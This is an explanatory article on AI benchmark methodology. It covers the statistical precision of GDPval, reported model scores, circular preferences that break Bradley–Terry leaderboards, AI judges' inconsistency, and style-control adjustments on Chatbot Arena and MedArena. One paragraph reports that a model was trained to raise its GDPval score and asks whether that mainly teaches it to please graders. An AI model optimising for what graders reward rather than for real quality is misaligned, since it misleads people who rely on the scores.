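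The ICLR version also gives more detail about recruitment and pay, and describes the tasks more narrowly as "digital knowledge-work". It includes a warning that people could misuse the results to make premature claims about AI replacing jobs.

### How precise is 47.6%?

Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. If all of these comparisons were independent, the standard error at a 50% win rate would be:

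√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,980) = 1.1 percentage points

But the nine comparisons on a task have a lot in common. They share the same request, the same reference files and the same professional's deliverable. If that professional had a bad day, the model might win all nine. In the extreme case, in which all nine verdicts on a task always agree, the extra eight add no information and there are really only 220 results:

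√(0.5 × 0.5 / 220) = 3.4 percentage points

The true figure lies between these two. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same task, from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement, the standard error is:

1.12 × √(1 + 8ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, for example, it would be 2.1 points.

For Claude Opus 4.1, a 95% interval would run from 45.4% to 49.8% if the comparisons were independent, and from 41.0% to 54.2% in the extreme case. The wider interval includes 50%, but that wouldn't show that Claude matched the professionals, because its score counts every tie as a win.

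Claude's lead of 8.8 points over GPT-5 is 5.5 standard errors if all the comparisons were independent, but only 1.8 if the comparisons on each task count as a single result. But both models did the same 220 tasks against the same professionals, so some of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. Claude was therefore probably ahead, at least in the software that OpenAI used.

Scores for individual sectors and occupations are much less certain than the overall score. Most sectors have 25 tasks, which gives a standard error of 3.3 to 10 points. Each occupation has only five, which raises the standard error to between 7.5 and 22 points. That is far too few tasks to show that a model outperforms lawyers but not accountants.

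### Scores since 2025

OpenAI went on to use GDPval in announcements of new models:

| Model | Published by OpenAI | Wins | Wins or ties | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | – | 47.6% | Experts |
| GPT-5 | December 2025 | 35.5% | 38.8% | Experts |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 49.8% | 70.9% | Experts |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 60.0% | 74.1% | Experts |
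| GPT-5.3-Codex | March 2026 | – | 70.9% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | – | 83.0% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | – | 82.0% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 84.9% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | – | 82.3% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | – | 80.3% | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | – | 67.3% | Not stated |

The largest gain came with GPT-5.2 Thinking, whose wins-or-ties rate was 32 points higher than that of GPT-5, released a few months earlier. OpenAI's models had gained less between GPT-4o and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) calls GPT-5.2 Thinking the company's first model to perform "at or above a human expert level".

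More than half of that gain came from ties, which rose from 3.3% of comparisons for GPT-5 to 21.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Thinking won just under half of its comparisons, 14.3 points more than GPT-5, and lost 29.1% to the professionals.

OpenAI also reported results without ties. This may be the clearest of the three measures, because 50% means that the two sides are level. GPT-5.2 Thinking was well ahead of the professionals by this measure too, winning 61.0% of the comparisons, while GPT-5 won 37.1%.

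The choice of measure also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.2 Pro led GPT-5.2 Thinking by 3.2 points on wins or ties but by 10.2 points on wins alone. Readers therefore need to know which measure a single published GDPval score uses. The research organisation Epoch AI shows win rates by default and offers wins or ties as an option.

For later models, OpenAI published only the combined rate of wins and ties. *Introducing GPT‑5.4* says the model matched or beat professionals in 83.0% of comparisons, and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives 84.9% for its successor. Neither says whether experts or an AI model judged the work, which matters because OpenAI had built an automated grader for GDPval that it described as less reliable than experts.

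In both generations, the more expensive Pro model scored slightly lower than the standard one. That could be chance, or the Pro models may have had more outright wins and fewer ties, as GPT-5.2 Pro did. There is no way to tell without the win rates. The 1.9-point gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 could also be chance, since the standard error of each score would be between 0.8 and 2.4 points if OpenAI used the same number of comparisons as in the original study.

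Some of the improvement since GPT-5 may come from changes in test conditions. GPT-5.2 Thinking had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 did not. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at a higher reasoning effort than GPT-5.2, so it could spend more computation on each task. In the original study, raising the reasoning effort improved o3's score by up to 4.3 points and GPT-5's by up to 6.1. Gains of this size could account for part of the 12 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but they are too small to explain the rise from 39% to 85%.

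Developers can also train models for this kind of task. When OpenAI launched GDPval, it reported that it had trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to try to raise its score, and that the score improved. It's unclear from the scores alone whether such training makes a model better at professional work in general or mainly better at producing what GDPval's graders like.

### From professionals back to models

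In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported scores from GDPval-AA v2, the second edition of Artificial Analysis's version of the test, instead of GDPval win rates. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. These Elo-style scores imply that Claude Fable 5 would beat GPT-5.6 Sol about 52% of the time, and that GPT-5.6 Sol would beat GPT-5.5 about 81%.

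Once a model wins or ties 85% of its comparisons with professionals, that rate has little room left to show improvement, so comparing the model with other models becomes more useful.

However, there is no reliable way to convert one kind of score into the other. GPT-5.5 won or tied against professionals in 84.9% of comparisons, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 67.3%. If ties count as wins, the Bradley–Terry formula gives GPT-5.5 a 73% chance of beating Gemini. In GDPval-AA v2, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 962, which puts GPT-5.5's chance of beating it at about 96%. The two tests ran the models separately and under different conditions, and the Bradley–Terry formula may not work well for both human and model opponents.

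GPT-6 Astra came next. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as state-of-the-art on professional work but doesn't include a GDPval score, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) points out. Astra may well produce better work than GPT-5.5, given how much it improved on other tests, but the announcement doesn't report how often experts would choose that work over a professional's.

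## What if preferences run in a circle?

Bradley–Terry puts every model on a single scale, but real comparisons don't always fit one. Suppose a leaderboard has three models and three equally common types of task, and every judge agrees on the order for each type:

| Task type | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | A | B | C |
| Legal memos | B | C | A |
| Slide decks | C | A | B |

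Suppose model A beats model B on spreadsheets and slide decks, B beats model C on spreadsheets and memos, and C beats A on memos and slide decks. Each model beats the next on two-thirds of tasks, so the overall preferences form a circle. Statisticians call this intransitivity. It occurs here even though no judge has made a mistake and the models have a clear order within each type of task.

Each model wins 67% of its comparisons with one opponent and 33% with the other, for an average of 50%. Bradley–Terry therefore rates all three equal and predicts an even split for every pair, although every pair actually splits 67% to 33%. More votes would only narrow the confidence intervals around the equal scores.

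A fixed baseline gives a clear order, but the order depends on which model is the baseline:

| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 33% | 67% | C, A, B |
| B | 67% | – | 33% | A, B, C |
| C | 33% | 67% | – | B, C, A |

With A as the baseline, the rating formula puts C 240 points ahead of B, which implies that C would beat B 80% of the time. In fact C loses to B on two-thirds of tasks.

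Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents. If someone adds a copy of C under another name, and every pair meets equally often, A faces two opponents that usually beat it and only one that it usually beats. Its average win rate falls to 44%, while B's rises to 56%. A Bradley–Terry fit puts B 29 points above C and A 29 points below C. A is last, 58 points behind B, even though it still beats B on two-thirds of tasks. Giving less weight to common matchups, as Arena does, wouldn't prevent this, because every pair in the example already counts equally.

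### How much order does a ranking need?

Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out three degrees of stochastic transitivity, where "stochastic" means that the rules concern probabilities. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Each rule then requires something different of A against C:

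| Rule | How often A must beat C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 60%, the smaller of the two rates |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 70%, the larger of the two rates |
| Bradley–Terry | Exactly 78%, because the odds multiply |

Weak transitivity is enough to rank models, and the circle above violates it. Strong transitivity also guarantees that the better of two models does at least as well as the other against every opponent, so the choice of baseline can't reverse their order.

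A rating can put the wrong option first even when preferences don't run in a circle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A beats both B and C about 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. Although A beats both of the others, Bradley–Terry ranks B first because B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%. These preferences satisfy weak transitivity but not strong transitivity.

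### Where do circles come from?

The circle in the three-model example comes from adding up results on different tasks. Three equal groups of voters in place of the three types of task would produce the same circle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. The French mathematician Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox. An arena mixes tasks and voters, so either could produce a circle there.

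A single grader's preferences can also run in a circle on a single task. Suppose three memos rank, from best to worst, ABC for accuracy, BCA for clarity and CAB for brevity. A grader who picks whichever memo is better on two of the three qualities will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. On 100 prompts, *Back to Blackwell* (2026) compared an AI judge that considered a whole checklist at once with one that considered each item separately. Separate judgments led to fewer circles, but some remained.

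Limited attention may have a similar effect. Xing points out that a nearly even vote can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that voters rarely notice. A formatting fault, for example, is easier to spot than a wrong figure in a long report. If the important difference is obvious in one pair and hidden in another, the results may not fit a single scale.

Judges can also produce circles by mistake. Three comparisons among three answers have eight possible outcomes, two of which are circles, so a judge who flipped a coin each time would produce a circle in 25% of trios. Random errors tend to cancel out over many votes, but circles caused by real differences between tasks or voters remain.

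### How often do AI judges go in circles?

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions ranging from information searches to coding problems. AlpacaEval normally uses GPT-4-Turbo to compare each model's answers with a fixed baseline, also from GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers instead had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models with one another, and repeated part of the experiment with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge.

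AI judges often favour an answer because of where it appears, so the researchers used position switching. The judge saw each pair in both orders, twice per order, and they averaged the four results. They then counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences among three models formed a circle, for trios with different gaps in ability:

| Gap between first and second model | Gap between second and third | Circles, GPT-4-Turbo | Circles, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
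|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Wide | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Wide | Narrow | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Narrow | Wide | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Narrow | Narrow | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences ran in a circle most often when all three models were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of circular preferences was little better than the 25% expected from coin flips, however much the models differed. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdict on at least one pair.

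Position switching reduced GPT-4-Turbo's circles by 17% to 44% compared with showing each pair once in a random order, but it didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo also produced some circles on instructions where the order of the answers never changed its verdict, so position bias can't be the only cause. Giving the judge a checklist helped slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but led to more circles. Letting it declare ties also led to more circles.

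When the researchers averaged over all the instructions, they found no circles of three models among the 20 they compared. The win rates still departed slightly from a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time.

Even so, the rankings depended on the baseline. The researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of places. Xu and colleagues conclude that fixed-baseline rankings are unreliable. That seems a little harsh, because when two close models swap places, both count as having moved, and a win rate based on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so some swaps would happen by chance.

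Their alternative was a round robin, in which every model is compared with every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. This modestly improved agreement with Chatbot Arena. After an adjustment for answer length, the usual AlpacaEval ranking ordered about 17 of the 190 pairs of models differently from Chatbot Arena, and the round robin ordered about 13 differently. Without the adjustment, the figures were 35 and 30. Adjusting for length therefore improved agreement much more than switching to a round robin did.

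### Do newer judges do better?

Both of those judges date from 2023. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports circles in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 when they judged long answers to questions. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Xu and colleagues' because the tests differ, but they show that newer judges can still produce circles.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, on four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. Each model saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the question. In nearly every case, the choices violated strong transitivity more than random noise around a single ranking could explain. This was also true within a single wording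 and order.

They suggest that each model's answers mix several consistent rankings, much as an election combines the rankings of different voters. A mix of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did, but it can't be the whole explanation. For Gemma 4 31B, a single ranking was enough to describe the choices on three of the four tasks, even though those choices were inconsistent. City populations and half-lives have a correct order, so if a model's answers about them run in a circle, some of those answers must be wrong.

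*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives another sign that these circles aren't simply noise. The researchers asked three small models which households most urgently needed housing and which emergency patients to treat first. The share of circles stayed about the same as the researchers added cases. If Bradley–Terry were right and the cases were evenly spaced on its scale, circles would have become rarer, because most pairs would be far apart. Having fewer circles also didn't make a model's rankings more repeatable. Llama was the most consistent within a run on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next.

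The choice of baseline also matters. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried each of 22 models as the baseline on 750 prompts, with five AI judges and 866,250 comparisons in total. The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using the middling Gemma 3 27B as the baseline put about 5 of the 231 model pairs in a different order from a full round robin. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, put about 21 in a different order.

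This problem comes more from lost information than from circular preferences. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about which of the other models was better.

### Do people's votes go in circles?

Most pairs of models on an arena have few votes, so the majority can easily be wrong. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists one circle in early Chatbot Arena data. Users preferred RWKV-4-Raven-14B to ChatGLM-6B, ChatGLM-6B to GPT4All-13B-Snoozy, and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy to RWKV-4-Raven-14B. These preferences are based on raw vote shares for weak models from 2023, and another model still beat every opponent.

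Xing ran a test on the public set of 57,477 Arena votes, the same set in which deleting two votes changed the leader. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The test relies on the fact that, under Bradley–Terry, the odds around any loop of models must multiply to 1. In the three-model example, they multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

In the Arena votes, 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was circular, meaning no set of single scores could reproduce it. To see how much of this could be chance, Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which Bradley–Terry was exactly right. The circular share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only one simulation in twenty. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well models with and without a single scale fit the votes, gave a similar result (p = 0.007).

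A single scale fits people's votes closely but not perfectly. After allowing for noise, Xing estimates the loss at 0.0013 bits per comparison, roughly the loss from being two percentage points off when predicting an even contest. The test doesn't show that any three models form a majority circle, or that limited attention causes the misfit, since mixing different prompts and voters could produce the same pattern.

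In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) looked at that mixture in 89,193 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted separate ratings for different languages, language families and types of task. The top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average from one language family to another. Grok 4, one of those five, came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Language made much more difference than the type of task.

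Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They stress that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against opposite votes on the same pair, but an ordinary 64–36 split also cancels 72% of votes, 36 from each side. They also say that a 50-point lead means a 53% chance of winning, but on Arena's scale it means 57%. They tested each group's ratings on the same votes that produced them, with as few as 50 votes in a group. However, scores varied much less across random groups of votes, so the differences between languages are probably at least partly real.

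Such differences make circles possible but don't guarantee them. If 60% of voters had the same ranking, the majority would follow it on every pair, whatever the other 40% thought.

Failing to find a circle doesn't prove there isn't one, because there may be too few votes to detect it. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) therefore reverses the usual test. The new test assumes that weak transitivity fails and rejects that assumption only if every trio is clearly free of circles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 votes to 40. The test statistic is 4.03, just short of the 4.23 needed to rule out a circle at the 5% level. If each split were 52% to 48%, each pair would need about 2,600 votes to reach that threshold.

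Toyoda tried the test only on simulated data, and it requires the same number of comparisons for every pair. Arena's votes are spread too thinly and unevenly for its whole leaderboard to pass such a test. Circles among today's leading models are therefore still possible, but none of these studies has shown one.

### What do the alternatives give up?

A round robin removes the dependence on one baseline, but its results still depend on the pool of opponents, which is why A fell when a copy of C was added. It also requires many comparisons. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so comparing each pair once on GDPval's 220 public tasks would take 41,800 expert judgments, or about 20 years of full-time work at an hour each. Xu and colleagues propose a tournament that needs fewer comparisons because it matches each new model with opponents close to its own level. In a pool of 20, a new model would need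 about five matchups, and the final rankings were nearly as good as a round robin's.

Another option is to give each model two numbers instead of one. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, describe a version in which model i has coordinates (x_i, y_i) and the log odds of beating model j are:

log odds = x_i × y_j − y_i × x_j

If every y is 1, this becomes x_i − x_j, which is ordinary Bradley–Terry. If both coordinates can vary, A, B and C can be placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle around the origin so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes models that use longer lists of numbers in the same way to represent circular preferences in training data.

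Giving each model two numbers instead of one doubles how many must be estimated from the same votes, and a point on a plane doesn't show which model is best. Liu and colleagues still turn the points into a single list, choosing the order that best fits the pairwise results. They tested this on 3,600 small samples, each with seven similar models, five questions and one AI judge. In 34.7% of the samples, at least three models formed a majority circle. The judge had scored each answer separately, so these circles came entirely from combining results across questions. With only five questions per sample, many of the circles may reflect the particular questions used.

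Separate ratings for each group deal with the cause more directly. In the three-model example, a rating for each type of task would remove the circle, and someone who only needs spreadsheets would know to choose A. But each group has fewer votes, and a group with a tenth of the votes has margins of error about three times as wide. Circles may also remain within a group.

Moondra and colleagues try to limit the number of groups by choosing a small portfolio of rankings. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. But a vote counts as covered if any of the five predicts it well, so rankings can cover many votes just by disagreeing with each other. A ranking and its reverse would cover almost every vote, as long as the scores were far enough apart. A portfolio is useful only if people can tell in advance which ranking applies to them, as they can when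 rankings are grouped by language.

Elections have the same problem, and voting theory offers several rules for turning pairwise results into a list:

| Rule | How it ranks models | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | By average win rate | Depends on the pool of opponents |
| Copeland | By number of opponents beaten | Treats a 51% win like a 90% win |
| Kemeny | By the order that best fits all the pairwise results | Very slow to compute exactly for many models |
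| Schulze | By the strongest chains of wins, where a chain is as strong as its weakest link | Harder to explain, and ignores most other results |

In Xing's example, where A narrowly beats everyone and B beats C by a wide margin, Borda puts B first and the other three rules put A first. In the three-model circle, all four rules produce a three-way tie because the results don't favour any model. Adding the copy of C breaks that tie in B's favour under every rule except Schulze's. A leaderboard could also leave the order incomplete. Okahara and colleagues suggest ranking blocks of competitors, or drawing a chart that shows only the pairwise wins with strong evidence.

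### Two models against the same professionals

GDPval's professionals are a fixed baseline, so its win rates have the same limits. Suppose models X and Y each complete 100 tasks, and experts rank their deliverables with the professional's:

| Tasks | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Y | X | Professional |
| 50 | Professional | Y | X |

Both models have a 50% win rate against the professionals, yet Y beats X on every task. This can happen even though the experts' ranking on each task is consistent, because the win rates don't measure how the models compare when both beat the professional or both lose.

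This gap grows as models improve. If two models each beat the professionals on 85% of tasks, with no ties, their wins must overlap on at least 70% of tasks. On those tasks, a comparison with the professional can't show which model did better, just as o3's many wins couldn't separate the models it beat. This may also help explain why GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much larger when Artificial Analysis compared models with each other.

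Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise researchers who have a natural baseline to use it, but to draw no conclusions about other pairs. Professionals are the natural baseline for testing whether a model can match human work. Someone choosing between two models needs to compare the models' deliverables directly, preferably on the kind of task the chosen model will be used for.

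## Do judges reward style over substance?

Comparing two models' deliverables directly avoids the problem of a fixed baseline, but the result still depends on what the judges notice. Two sample conversations in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* show that some mistakes are much easier to notice than others. In one, a user asked for a ten-word sentence in which each word is one letter longer than the last. The chatbot's sentence began "I see a big cat", and anyone can find the mistake at the second word by counting letters. In the other, a user asked which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. The chatbot named James Dean and added emoji, the dog's nickname, the year it died and three sources. Checking any one of those details would probably take longer than reading the whole answer.

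Even when accuracy is this hard to check, a judge can see at a glance that one answer is longer, better laid out, friendlier or more confident. Those cues have some value, because people who know a subject often have more to say about it and say it with more confidence. But a model can produce all of them even when it is wrong. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI judges rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

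### Estimating the effect of style

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, tried to separate the two. Users had been asking why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

logit P(i beats j) = b_i − b_j + g × (difference in style)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). The value of g measures how strongly voters favour a feature when the models' strengths are held equal. LMSYS used a separate g for each of four features: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases.

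LMSYS divided each difference between two answers by the total, as (A − B) / (A + B), so that the same gap counts for more when the answers are short. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS then rescaled the features so that their effects could be compared.

Suppose models A and B meet 1,000 times. In 800 of these battles A's answer is longer by one unit, and A wins 62% of them. In the other 200 it is shorter by one unit, and A wins 50%. A therefore wins 596 votes in all, which gives it a lead of 68 rating points if nobody adjusts for style. With the style term, the two groups of votes give two equations:

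(b_A − b_B) + g = ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49

(b_A − b_B) − g = ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0

In the solution, b_A − b_B and g are both about 0.245. If the answers were equally long, A would win 56% of the votes and lead by 43 points. The other 25 points of its actual lead came from length.

In the real votes, LMSYS estimated g at 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the features were rescaled in the usual way, so that one unit is one standard deviation, a model whose answer is one unit longer than an equally strong opponent's wins about 56% of the time.

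### What the adjustment did to the rankings

Five models shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena before the adjustment. Afterwards they ranged from 4th to 18th:

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August version) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
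| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts, although LMSYS wrote in its summary that the model rose substantially. Claude 3 Opus rose more, from 14th to 7th on hard prompts.

Adjusting for formatting changed Claude 3 Opus's rank much more than adjusting for length did, even though length had by far the larger effect on votes. This is partly because answers with many lists also tend to be long. The estimated effect of lists was 0.031 when LMSYS adjusted for both length and formatting, but 0.111 when it adjusted for formatting alone, because the higher figure included some of the effect of length. Ranks also exaggerate these changes, since a few points can move a model several places where scores are close.

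In April 2025, LMArena added emoji and tone to its list of style features, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, at 54%. LMArena suggests this may be because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and like it when it does.

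These raw win rates probably overstate the effect of tone, because they don't account for which models wrote the cheerful answers. The regression does, and its estimates were 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. Emoji made almost no difference. Still, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell when LMArena adjusted for formatting and tone together, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

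Arena's leaderboard has used style control by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a study that uses the same method for its own ratings. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The search leaderboard, however, has used the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit by default since August 2025, when Arena noticed that style affected votes differently there.

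The default text scores therefore predict votes between answers of similar length and formatting. Gemini 4 Carbon's predicted 56% win rate against Kimi K3 would change if one of them usually wrote longer answers. People who use the models see the answers as written, so the unadjusted ranking may be more relevant to them, provided that the answers voters liked were also correct.

### The AlpacaEval adjustment

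*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French arena, explains that Arena's method developed from length-controlled AlpacaEval. Dubois and colleagues (2024) used a regression to estimate how much the choices of AlpacaEval's AI judge depended on answer length, then calculated what each model's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

They measured length differently from Arena:

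tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a fairly large one. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, and a difference of three gives 0.995. But an extra 20 tokens count the same whether the other answer has 20 tokens or 500, which Arena's proportional measure was meant to avoid.

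In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the adjustment roughly halved AlpacaEval's disagreements with Chatbot Arena. But Arena's voters also favoured long answers, so agreement with them doesn't prove that AlpacaEval's AI judge is accurate. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave.

### One estimate, three explanations

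In the two-model example, A won 62% of the votes when its answers were longer and 50% when they were shorter. There are at least three possible reasons for the difference.

A's longer answers may have been better because of the information they added. If someone asks how to treat a burn, and only the longer answer covers when to see a doctor, that is a good reason to prefer it. Adjusting for length then takes away credit that A deserved.

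Or A may write more when it has more relevant information. LMSYS gives the example of a model that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes the answer longer and may also make it better. The regression would still treat part of A's advantage as style, even though cutting the explanation from the finished answer wouldn't make the conclusion wrong.

The remaining possibility is that voters take length as a sign of thoroughness, or get tired and stop checking. A long answer can then win despite its errors, or even because its length makes them harder to find. This is the case where the adjustment works as intended.

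The regression gives the same g of 0.245 in all three cases because it uses only the votes and the lengths. More votes would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and hoped to run randomised trials. A good trial would show voters the same content in different styles and have specialists check its accuracy separately. Yang and colleagues' test with lawyers, in which the better answers were sometimes shorter, partly met this standard.

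Style control also can't adjust for stylistic features it doesn't measure, such as confidence. Suppose two answers about a medicine have the same length and layout, but one confidently gives the wrong dose while the other gives the right dose and mentions some doubt. If voters choose the confident answer, the regression credits the whole win to the model's strength, because every measured difference in style is zero. Arena's four original features don't include confidence, and it would be hard to add because confident answers sound much the same whether they are right or wrong.

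### What clinicians prefer

Voters who know the subject should be less swayed by style. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena that only clinicians can use. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had submitted 1,571 preferences between 12 models, on questions they had written themselves. They asked, for example, which antibiotics to prescribe when a patient leaves hospital, or how to explain levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, to a patient. The median clinician spent 55 seconds on a comparison, and the average was 2.5 minutes because some took much longer. The researchers say users of the general arena typically spend only a few seconds.

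Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their preferences. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, about a fifth concerned accuracy, and only about 10% concerned references. According to the paper's abstract, clinicians cited clarity more often than accuracy, but in its results accuracy was the second most common reason, after depth and detail.

Some clinicians did check the content. One noticed that a model had cited a nonexistent reference, and another explained in detail why a model had misread an image of brain tissue. But nine in ten preferences came without a reason, and people who give reasons may not know what influenced them. Wu and colleagues did not check which answers were correct, and they warn that clinicians may have preferred some answers that were persuasive but wrong.

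The reasons also varied by task. Presentation and clarity made up 60% of the reasons for requests about communicating with patients, where the clinician is mostly asking for a clear explanation. Adjusting those votes to remove the benefit of clear writing would make the ranking less useful.

The researchers then fitted a style-control regression of their own. These were its estimates, where a positive number means that clinicians preferred answers with more of the feature:

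| Feature | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 |
| Headings | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 |

Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. The regression's interval for length includes zero, and Wu and colleagues conclude that length does not meaningfully affect how clinicians see quality. The data are too limited to support that conclusion, because the interval also includes 0.249, the estimate for Chatbot Arena's general users. Clinicians may favor long answers as much as those users do.

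The results also suggest, oddly, that clinicians like bold text a great deal and dislike lists. These two effects are hard to separate because of how the researchers counted list items. They looked for a hyphen or asterisk followed by a space, but many bold phrases also end with an asterisk followed by a space, so they probably counted some bold text as lists.

Wu and colleagues stress that the ratings with and without style control had a correlation of 0.96, but the order at the top still changed. With style control, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from 1,139 points to 1,093, behind GPT-4o on 1,110, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points but stayed near the bottom. The correlation is high mainly because the weakest and strongest models were more than 300 points apart, so it is weak evidence about close contests. The leading scores had margins of error of 35 to 53 points, so the study can't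 show which of the leading models clinicians would prefer if style were equal.

### When formatting is part of the job

Professional work often needs good formatting to be useful, whereas a chatbot's answer can be useful without headings. Graders who mark professional work down for serious formatting faults are judging whether anyone could use it. If the labels on a stage plot overlap, the crew may plug a microphone into the wrong channel. A slide with half its text cut off is missing some of its content, and a client will send back a report full of black squares.

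GPT-5 often made mistakes of this kind in GDPval. Black squares appeared in more than half of the PDFs it produced, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what Patwardhan and colleagues call egregious formatting errors. To deal with this, the researchers wrote a long general prompt instructing the model to convert every page or slide to an image, look for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read, fix any problems and check everything again. The prompt also banned an unusual hyphen character that some computers display badly.

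GPT-5 looked at its own files as images in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

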